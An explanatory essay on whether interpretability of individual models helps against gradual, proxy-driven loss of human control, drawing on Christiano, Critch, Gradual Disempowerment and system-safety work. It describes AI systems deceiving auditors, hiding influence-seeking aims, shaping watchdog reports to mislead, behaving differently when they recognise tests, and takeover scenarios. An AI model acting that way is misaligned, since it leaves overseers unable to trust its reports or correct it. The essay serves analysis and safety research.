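# Does understanding individual AI models help against a slow, proxy-driven loss of control?

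## How control could be lost slowly, and what it means to look inside a model

Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to steer or correct the systems they depend on, with no single decisive event. Some researchers think AI could cause it as firms and governments hand more of their decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets. Single-model interpretability is research that explains one AI model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Researchers disagree about how much such explanations would help if control were lost this way. An ordinary case that didn't involve AI makes the disagreement easier to understand.

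From at least 2000 until 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo published its cross-sell metric, the number of accounts and products per retail household. It presented the metric's growth to investors as proof that its strategy of meeting customers' needs was working. In 2020 the bank settled with the Justice Department for $3 billion and admitted that millions of accounts and products were unauthorised or fraudulent. According to the department's *Statement of Facts*, managers set sales goals that staff could not meet by selling things people wanted, so staff forged signatures and opened accounts without telling the customers. During 2013 the metric rose by 0.11, and the bank reported a record. Of that rise, 0.04 came from a product the bank had newly added to the count, and the rest came from accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

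The cross-sell metric was a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the outcome they care about. Its failure is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a guide to a goal. The mildest needs no dishonesty. Suppose the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the real goal. If G and the noise both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, cases that score 4 on M have an average G of only 2, because on average half of a high score is luck. Choosing cases by M still improves G, but by less than the score suggests. A second, worse failure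 occurs when pressure to raise M pushes a system into extreme conditions where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. A third occurs when the person in charge acts on the measure directly, like a teacher who raises grades by changing them. The fourth kind is adversarial: other people with their own aims may learn what the measure rewards and supply exactly that, as happened at Wells Fargo's branches.

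It doesn't take a profit motive either. At the veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, waiting times counted towards staff bonuses, and the system reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment. Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reported that federal inspectors sampled 226 patients and found an average wait of 115 days.

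Manheim and Garrabrant's important point for AI is that the damage depends on how much power goes into raising the proxy. A machine-learning system can try millions of tricks to raise it, compared with the few that a bank clerk with a quota can try.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a scenario on this difference in *What failure looks like*, which he posted to the forum LessWrong in March 2019. The first part of the post is titled "You get what you measure".

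Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on Bob and people like him, and keep the ones that work. If they instead want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error is no use, because no quick result shows whether they helped. They would have to understand what they were doing and why it should work. Christiano gives other pairs of goals in which only the first can be measured quickly: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their effective control over resources.

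Machine learning is large-scale trial and error. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise a score, so it needs some way to compute that score. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano claims that machine learning will strengthen this tendency until optimisation for easily measured goals shapes the direction of society more than human deliberation does.

The early steps bring real progress. Companies that use the new systems serve their customers, and people get richer. Later, the remaining ways to raise profit are mostly manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. The usual indicators still look good because the systems are optimising them. Christiano expects thoughtful people to be uncertain whether things are going well, because the trend would look much like corporate lobbying or the familiar failures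 of human organisations, and there may be no moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong.

At first, people can correct abuses by improving the proxy and forbidding the worst conduct. But as the economy grows too complicated for unaided human reasoning, people need machine learning to repair the proxies too. The repairing system needs its own measurable target, which is itself a proxy, so the original problem recurs. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually a large reform has to overcome the combined effect of millions of systems whose scores it would lower.

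In the comments under the post, Christiano conceded that the period he was describing might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and an outright takeover by machines. "Gradual" therefore describes the lack of a decisive moment better than it describes a number of years. He also made clear that he did not mean crude failures. Developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, and video of the results would still look fine to human raters when control was already slipping. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, doubted in the same exchange that this halfway state could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks, but if they have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly everything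 else. His objection seems sound as far as it goes, and it raises the value of any tool that works early, but it does not establish which outcome is more likely.

The second part of Christiano's post describes a different danger, which people often confuse with the first. Training searches through many possible ways for a model to behave, and some of them may amount to seeking influence for its own sake. A model that behaved this way would also score well in training, since scoring well is how it gains influence. Selecting for models that seem well behaved would then favour the ones best at seeming so. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, made it possible for many of them to fail at once, beyond recovery. Unlike the systems in the first part, which pursue the wrong targets because people gave them those targets, these systems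 have an aim that nobody gave them and a reason to conceal it. Christiano admits there is no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy. Still, inspecting one model might reveal a concealed aim, while it is much less obvious what an inspector should look for in a model that openly does its job.

### Institutions that no longer need people

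Bad proxies are only one way control could be lost slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need their labour, thinking and consent. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

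The first example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and their spending no longer steers production towards what they want. Firms that insist on human oversight also lose ground to competitors that don't.

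Cultural beliefs and practices have also always needed people to hold them, so an ideology that ruined its communities tended to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems generate and pass on among themselves would not be limited in this way. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can listen to them less. A state with AI police and armies that never refuse an order could depend on its citizens even less.

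We also can't rely on one institution to rescue another. A government might tax the profits of AI and share them with people who no longer earn wages. That would keep them fed, but they would depend on the state when it no longer depended on them.

For interpretability, the most important part of the argument is that this drift can happen while every AI system follows its operator's instructions. If so, aligning each system with its operator would not be enough. However, the mechanism is better developed than the evidence for it. The labour share measures how much the economy needs workers, but not how much of an institution's decent conduct comes from that need. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to build them, at least for some decades.

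*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or its prospects, while an accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Christiano's first part resembles the accumulative kind, though it can end without any collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that the leading AI companies' capability tests are typically based on the sudden kind.

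### What there is to read inside a model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that turns text into numbers and those numbers into a prediction of the next piece of text. Its *weights* are numbers in that calculation set during training, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record both, but there are a great many of these numbers and none is labeled.

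A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. They collect texts for which they know the answer, run them through the model, save the activations, and fit a formula that separates the yeses from the noes. Then they test the formula on texts it has not seen. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes work on whether activations encode the fact that a text is in French, which will do as an example. Imagine a toy model with only three activations, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and suppose that fitting produced this formula:

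score = 1.5 × a₁ − 1 × a₂ + 0 × a₃ − 2

A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. With invented numbers:

| Input | Activations (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Score | Probability that the text is French |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French sentence | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 | 3.0 + 1.0 + 0 − 2 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| An English sentence | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 − 2 = −2.5 | 0.08 |

The probe outputs yes for the first and no for the second, without taking the words as input. It doesn't use a₃, which may carry other information.

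Real probes work the same way on hundreds or thousands of activations. For *Undercurrent* (2026), researchers trained a probe on the activations of GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, using 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Each training run took about four minutes on a laptop. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the toxic one higher between 82% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes are also used in public products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses to catch misuse in the public versions of its Gemini model. They first had to design new kinds of probe, because existing ones performed poorly on inputs much longer than those they were trained on.

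A probe can also detect the wrong thing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as useful clues rather than explanations. To learn more, researchers remove or strengthen the pattern the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

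A probe also requires somebody to know which concept to look for, a limit that matters more for slow failures. The alternative is to search the activations for concepts without choosing them in advance. A *feature* is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of ups and downs across many numbers, that appears to stand for a recognisable concept. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a feature is more plausibly spread across many artificial neurons than confined to one, with each neuron taking part in many unrelated features. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

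A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. It has many more features available than there are activations, and its training penalises it for using more than a few at once. The French sentence in the table might come apart like this:

(2.0, −1.0, 0.5) = 2 × (1, −0.5, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1)

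Here two features are active, at strengths 2 and 0.5, and every other feature is at zero. A researcher finds that the texts that activate the first direction most strongly are all French, and names it "French". In a real model the sum only approximates the activations, and the naming is a matter of judgement. A name can mislead, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. A related method, the crosscoder, finds features for two models together, so researchers can see which ones the models share.

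These methods read one model at a time, but the slow scenario involves much more than one model. Somebody chooses a proxy, training fits a model to it, and the measured result diverges from the real outcome. The people in charge may not notice, or may notice but have too much to lose by acting. Noticing was not enough at Wells Fargo. Around 2015, executives of its retail business developed a second metric that counted only products customers had used, and they recognised that as many as a tenth of the accounts in the published figure had gone unused for a year. They considered releasing the new metric but never did, partly because they feared investors' questions. Which steps in the slow scenario could reading a model's activations reveal, and which could it prevent?

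## The case that understanding individual models would help

People who expect interpretability to help with slow failures mostly have one step in mind, the step where nobody notices that a measure has stopped tracking the real outcome. Put together from what several of them have written, their argument is:

1. A slow failure continues because people cannot tell real success from measured success.
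2. The AI systems involved may hold information about the difference.
3. If researchers could read that information, people could correct the measure or stop trusting it.
4. A slow failure leaves people time to do this.

If all four are true, reading individual models would help people keep control.

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), describes how people could lose track of real success. Machine-learning systems design factories, pick investments and run an army's drones. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge by results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look fine. People respond by adding cameras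 and penalising systems for frauds that come to light later. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look wrong next year, which for a long time is nearly the same as avoiding anything wrong.

People in the story also train watchdog systems to warn them. Some never find a problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Eventually nobody can tell true warnings from false ones, and people stop listening. A second source of evidence would be valuable then. Training shaped the watchdog's report to satisfy somebody, but its activations might still contain what it had computed about the factory before it produced the report.

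Sometimes insiders can tell, though, as Wells Fargo's executives could from their unpublished metric when investors couldn't. In a case like that, it matters who sees the results of studying the model, because showing them only to managers adds little to what the managers already know.

In comments on his story, Christiano suggested a reason why a system would hold the missing information. Hiding a Ponzi scheme takes many small choices, such as how to arrange a financial statement so that an auditor looks elsewhere. Some system has to compare the possible statements and select the ones that will deceive, and it could hardly do so without representing what the auditor must not find. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model represents internally but does not report, and they have begun testing how much of it they can recover.

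This reasoning is weaker for simpler proxies. Suppose Wells Fargo had trained a model on branch records to raise the bank's cross-sell metric. The model would have needed to predict which accounts staff would open. Unless unwanted accounts tended to close before the bank counted them, training would not have rewarded the model for representing whether customers wanted the accounts, and a probe would have found no such representation. A probe is more likely to work on a large language model, since its training text includes a great deal about fraud and dissatisfied customers.

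Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives an early account of how reading a model's internals could lead to correcting it. Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. The use of interpretability that Olah ranked first was a "mulligan", or second try, in which developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned a dangerous proxy, discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with a game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration from the network's internals without looking at its mistakes.

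The mulligan works best when the model isn't deceptive, because a model that was trying to evade the tools might pass. But it only catches a model that learned a different target from the one its developers set. A model that had learned to raise the cross-sell metric because the bank wanted that would also pass.

Another of Olah's ideas, which he called a microscope, might do better here. Developers could train a model only to predict, never let it act, and then read out what it had learned about the world. Applied to Google Translate, for example, this would give people the program's knowledge of language rather than its translations. With a microscope trained on customers' later behaviour, a bank might learn what makes an account useful to someone and so find a better measure. But Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and he was betting mostly on his other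 ideas.

Christiano guessed that 3 to 30 years would separate a "kind of weird" world from one that AI had transformed completely, and he thought his story would be much less frightening at the slow end because people would have time to solve the problems. Hubinger agreed that interpretability is more useful if AI improves continuously. However, Olah expected models' concepts to become clearer only until about human-level performance, and then to become alien to us. In Christiano's story, the measures fail when AI is well past that level. Much of the time a slow failure allows may therefore come early, when models are easiest to interpret but hardly anyone sees a reason to study them. Hubinger hoped that overseers with AI assistance could keep up with stronger models, but someone would also have to check the assistants.

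### Asking the systems for advice

Some researchers go further and doubt that the slow scenario could happen at all if each AI system did what its own operator intended, which is called single-single alignment. They assume that the alignment tax, meaning the money, speed or performance that developers give up to achieve this, is small.

Christiano argued for a version of this in 2021, in reply to a story by another researcher, Andrew Critch. In Critch's story, automated companies trade with one another until they have used up resources that people need to live. Christiano asked why any company would do this if it were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading and, if food ran short, put as much effort into food as it had put into factories. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, similarly objected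 that the systems in the story were failing their own users, which made it a story about ordinary misalignment. Christiano wrote that every machine in his own story was misaligned too, since aligned watchdogs would have explained honestly what was going on.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the argument in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to train AI systems to give advice, and to ask them where different ways of running a company or a government would lead. If the answer is that humans would lose all their power, people will choose something else. They needn't be public-spirited or even cooperate to do this, because shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their power. They would be making a strange mistake if they handed an organisation to a system that served the organisation's mission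 statement instead of them. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

Greenblatt acknowledged that the argument isn't conclusive. People competing for power could in principle damage one another so badly that humans lost control of nearly everything, though he saw no plausible way for that to happen. He also said that advice might not be enough to solve problems that require coordination. And he worries that a few people could use AI to seize power from everyone else, which aligning each system with its operator would not prevent.

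*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes an older statement of the same hope by the researcher Matthew Barnett. Barnett reasoned that because the slow scenario involves no major deception, people could have AI predict the outcome and suggest remedies. This was his biggest reason for not considering the scenario more likely than not. But he also thought people might fail to act on the warning.

Interpretability matters to this argument because the advice has to be honest. Greenblatt made an exception for systems that deliberately give bad advice or hide that they aren't really trying. An operator can't rule these out by asking the adviser. Reading its activations might show that it had represented a danger and left it out of the answer, or that it had shaped the answer to please. Interpretability could also help keep the alignment tax low. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that probes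 need very little extra compute, because they mostly reuse numbers the model has already computed.

Someone also needs access to the model. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes that regulators require AI developers to give third parties deep access to their models' weights and to tools for training them further. Competing firms could then align the models with many different users, without the security risks of publishing the weights. They could also use this access to check whether the models give advice that serves the developer at the user's expense.

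### What if people don't want the advice?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Greenblatt with a dialogue between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. The optimistic side agreed that people don't want bad things to happen and will ask how to avoid them. The pessimistic side proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences won't create any.

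Byrnes gives examples of people who could have had good advice but didn't use it. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have told him that price controls would do harm, but he didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something else. Early in the Covid pandemic, American officials made it illegal to test people for the disease. Byrnes doubts that anyone would have asked an AI system whether to ban testing, even though it might have firmly advised against it. Junior officials would have asked about the standard procedure, senior ones would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and an obedient system would have answered both questions accurately.

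Byrnes also objected to Christiano's treating it as evidence of misalignment when people end up miserable or dead, on the grounds that nobody wanted that. He argued that people want conflicting things, such as a safe future and not having to rethink a cherished belief, so no system can give them everything they want. A system can also change what a person prefers by drawing attention to either the good or the bad consequence of a choice. It could therefore follow a person's wishes as well as any system could and still leave that person worse off.

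Developers could build systems that give priority to the wishes people would endorse after reflection. Byrnes thought this would be good, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would decide which of a user's wishes count. The system would change its users by design, and people might not have the control over it that alignment was supposed to secure.

A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* made the more practical objection that the adviser will usually belong to somebody. He imagined asking a wise assistant about the trend. It told him that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of the government, but that it couldn't help with that because government-aligned overseers were monitoring it. It offered him mental health advice instead.

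Another reply concerned the alignment tax. Suppose two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The first team survives, but its people are no longer in charge. Greenblatt roughly estimated that the careful team's chance of winning would fall from one half to one sixth. He thought people would suffer this loss once, whereas his opponent expected it to recur. The difference matters because losing a tenth of your influence once leaves you with 90% of it, while losing a tenth every year leaves you with about 4% after thirty years.

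There is an answer to Byrnes too, which another commenter adapted from an earlier argument of Christiano's. Christiano had imagined a world in which unaligned AI holds 1% of resources and people hold the other 99%. The AI spends everything it has on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of future influence is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

or close to 10%. That is much more than 1%, but people still have most of the influence, and they can copy whatever strategy works for the AI. The commenter applied this to advice. People who ignore their AI advisers will lose influence, but the people who listen will keep theirs, so humanity as a whole doesn't lose control. The listeners might also help the others to listen. Even if only 1% of people took good advice, the loss would be a hundredfold but would happen only once.

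That may be enough to show that control wouldn't pass entirely to machines, but the other 99% would still depend on the goodwill of a small minority. Interpretability could reassure the minority that their advisers were honest, but it wouldn't make the minority share power. Several participants in the discussion, including Greenblatt, considered this kind of concentration of power the more likely danger.

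### What interpretability researchers say their work is for

People who do or fund this research usually have other dangers in mind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued prominently for interpretability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a "brain scan" for models that would be likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users talk a model out of its restrictions. Developers would scan a model, fix the problems they found, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

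Researchers were still far from that goal when Amodei wrote. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. At a billion, they would have found about 3%. He also reported an encouraging test in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

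His essay also gives reasons unrelated to deception. In some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law requires companies to explain their decisions, so they can't use models they don't understand. Biologists would also like to understand the patterns found by models that predict DNA and protein sequences, a use close to Olah's microscope.

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of understanding models almost completely. It now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start with a way their work could make advanced AI safer, then choose a task on today's models that will show whether they are making progress. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a result from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of tests,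 because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran, a method that owed nothing to years of work towards complete understanding. The model then stopped treating the tests as tests, and they became informative again.

Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders according to a score for how well they reconstructed a model's activations. The score could go up, but he couldn't tell whether the work was helping anyone. The team learned only after trying the method on practical tasks that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple probes at detecting a concept the researcher already has in mind. This was a small, harmless case of pursuing a proxy, and a different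 measurement exposed it. The new tasks are also proxies, as Nanda acknowledges by calling them "proxy tasks".

The Google DeepMind team lists several ways its work could help. If a model plants a security flaw in important code, researchers could find out whether it was scheming or merely confused. They could build monitors for sabotage that need little compute, and detect models that perform badly on purpose. They could compare a model before and after safety training to see what the training changed (model diffing). They could also intervene during training to steer a model away from an unwanted way of solving a task, although the team concedes that better training data is a very strong alternative. Critics of the field say that methods that need fewer resources may work as well for many of its other uses.

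Some of these aims make sense only if a model deceives people. Others would still be useful if every model were honest:

| Aim | Does it need a deceptive model? | Use in a slow failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect lying and power-seeking (Amodei) | Yes | Rules out one cause |
| Monitor for sabotage and deliberate underperformance (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Helps people trust an adviser |
| Tell scheming from confusion (Google DeepMind) | No, since either answer is useful | Shows whether a harmful act was a mistake |
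| Stop a model from recognising tests (Google DeepMind) | No, only one that behaves differently when tested | Makes other measurements more reliable |
| Compare a model before and after training (Google DeepMind) | No | Shows what a new target taught the model |
| Find a wrongly learned proxy (Olah) | No, and deception makes it harder | Allows a second attempt at training |
| Read out what a model has learned (Olah) | No | May suggest a better measure |
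| Explain individual decisions (Amodei) | No | Lets customers and regulators object |

The systems in Christiano's second story don't fit neatly into either group. They have no secret aim, but they choose their reports to mislead, so a working lie detector would catch them. That makes research on deception more useful against slow failures than it first appears. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to address this way, because every system in it may be doing what its operator told it to do. A bank could apply every check in the table to a sales model, find that the model was honest and had learned its target correctly, and keep selling people accounts they didn't want.

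## The case that the failure lies between models and institutions

Suppose a teacher has fifty students and decides before the exam to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who invented the example in 1981, thought the quality of her paper didn't adequately explain her grade. If ten other students had also written original and thoughtful papers, there would still have been only one A. Mary got it because her paper was the best of the fifty and the teacher had decided to give only one A, and you can't learn either of these facts by studying her paper alone.

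Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, apply the example to machine learning. Explaining a component, such as Mary's paper, shows why it is the way it is. Explaining the structure shows what follows from the component being that way, given the rules and all the other components. If a tutor helped every student write a better paper, the class would still get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. If Mary dropped out, somebody else would get the A. Someone would have to change the teacher's mind for the class to get more As.

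Anyone who had all fifty papers and knew the grading rule could work out every grade, but the rule isn't in any of the papers. Similarly, a bank's sales model needn't contain any trace of how the bank pays its managers or what it tells its investors.

### An accurate model that harmed patients

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting cost made the algorithm discriminate against Black patients. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost on average $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients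 with the same risk score.

This can happen without any error in the model. In an invented example, two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One sees doctors easily and will cost $9,000 next year. The other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,200. The model predicts both costs exactly, and the hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, so only the first patient gets it. The second patient's costs then stay low, and next year's records make her look healthy again.

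A perfect account of this model would show which records it used and how much weight it gave to past costs. The account would be the same in a world where cheap patients were healthy and in one where they couldn't get an appointment. To tell these worlds apart, an investigator needs facts from outside the model:

- what the hospital uses the prediction for, since the same model would be harmless if it only helped to plan a budget;
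- how ill the patients are by some measure other than cost, such as signs of uncontrolled disease;
- which patients belong to which group;
- why the same illness costs less to treat in some of them.

To see that the proxy has failed, it is enough to know how the hospital uses the prediction and how ill the patients are. Knowing which groups the patients belong to shows whom the failure harms, and knowing why their costs are low suggests what to do about it. Good intentions are no substitute for this information, since *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers had explicitly worried about bias and still didn't see that their choice of proxy was hiding it.

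The case is a limited argument against looking inside models. Once people had the outside facts, they could repair the model, partly by training it to predict something closer to health. It was also a narrow model trained on hospital records, and a large language model would be more likely to represent the problem.

Sometimes an investigator needs both kinds of knowledge. Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a hiring model that takes 0.1 off a candidate's score for each year away from work. Among the applicants, 40% of women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of men have gaps, averaging one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 for women and 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for men. Someone inspecting the model could find the penalty. They would need data on the applicants to discover that the average penalty is ten times as large for women, and some knowledge of who looks after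 children to understand why. The company could then limit the penalty inside the model, or have a person review the candidates it affects.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general version of the argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click, as plenty of honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

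Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that AI safety is *sometimes* a model property. He meant that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also said their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to accidents. So the two sides mostly disagree about how many exceptions there are.

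Slow failures differ from phishing because a company that uses AI to run its business has a reason to give the model context, while a criminal has a reason to withhold it. An AI agent with access to a bank's complaints, staff emails and closed accounts would have the kind of context that a criminal leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker for such agents, although the bank still decides which records they get.

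### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Engineers who study accidents reached a similar view from experience with aircraft and medical machines. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, teaches that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but safety depends on whether the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, stays out of states that could lead to harm.

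In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe applies her lessons to AI. One of his examples is a model that predicts where crimes will occur. Its developers may adjust it until it passes a statistical test for fairness. But if officers use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests go into the records used to train the next version. The test doesn't cover what the officers do between versions. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe complains that the dominant discussion of AI safety, including the *International AI Safety Report* by 96 experts, mistakes the reliability of models for safety.

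Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and after two fatal crashes regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. A faulty sensor reading triggered the subsystem in both crashes, so this isn't a pure example. But the subsystem responded to the reading as its designers intended, and its good record in the tanker didn't show how it would perform in the airliner.

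Drawing on Leveson's work, Dobbe lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: goals that include safety limits, a way to act on the process, feedback about its current state, and an accurate model of how it works. People who use AI to control something must also understand how the AI behaves. Interpretability can help with that, but it can't replace feedback from the people affected.

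The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what happens without such feedback. Officials used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the officials' understanding of the process left out how a false accusation would affect a family. An explanation of each score would have given families something to contest. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind another Dutch fraud-detection system, partly because it didn't specify which facts could justify a high score. But officials wouldn't have learned from explanations of the scores that families were losing their homes.

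A model that anyone can inspect may be part of a system that nobody can inspect as a whole. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model with public weights writes a caring reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Researchers could read every activation of the model that wrote the reply and find nothing wrong, because the decision that mattered came earlier. Arguably they should have examined the classifier, but to know that, they would first need a map of the whole chain, and each company usually sees only its own part.

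System safety also has a weakness here. It starts by defining the losses people want to prevent, and its lessons come mostly from obvious disasters, but in Christiano's slow scenario people can't agree that they have lost anything. Kroll and colleagues also reject the debate about existential risk because they think it distracts from how real systems cause harm. Their evidence shows that reliable parts can make an unsafe system, but not that people are losing control of AI.

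### The production web

Critch applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). He begins with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it survives interference with any one participant and doesn't depend on who does which job. Mary's class has the same property, since somebody will get the A no matter who drops out.

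In his main story, companies buy software that advises managers and later replaces them. Companies that hold back lose business. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, in digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers are being harmed. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

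Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow so fast that strict countries relax theirs or fall behind. Both versions end the same way because competition keeps removing whoever is slower, and aligning or shutting down one company wouldn't prevent that. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving each AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, and he thinks both are arguably necessary.

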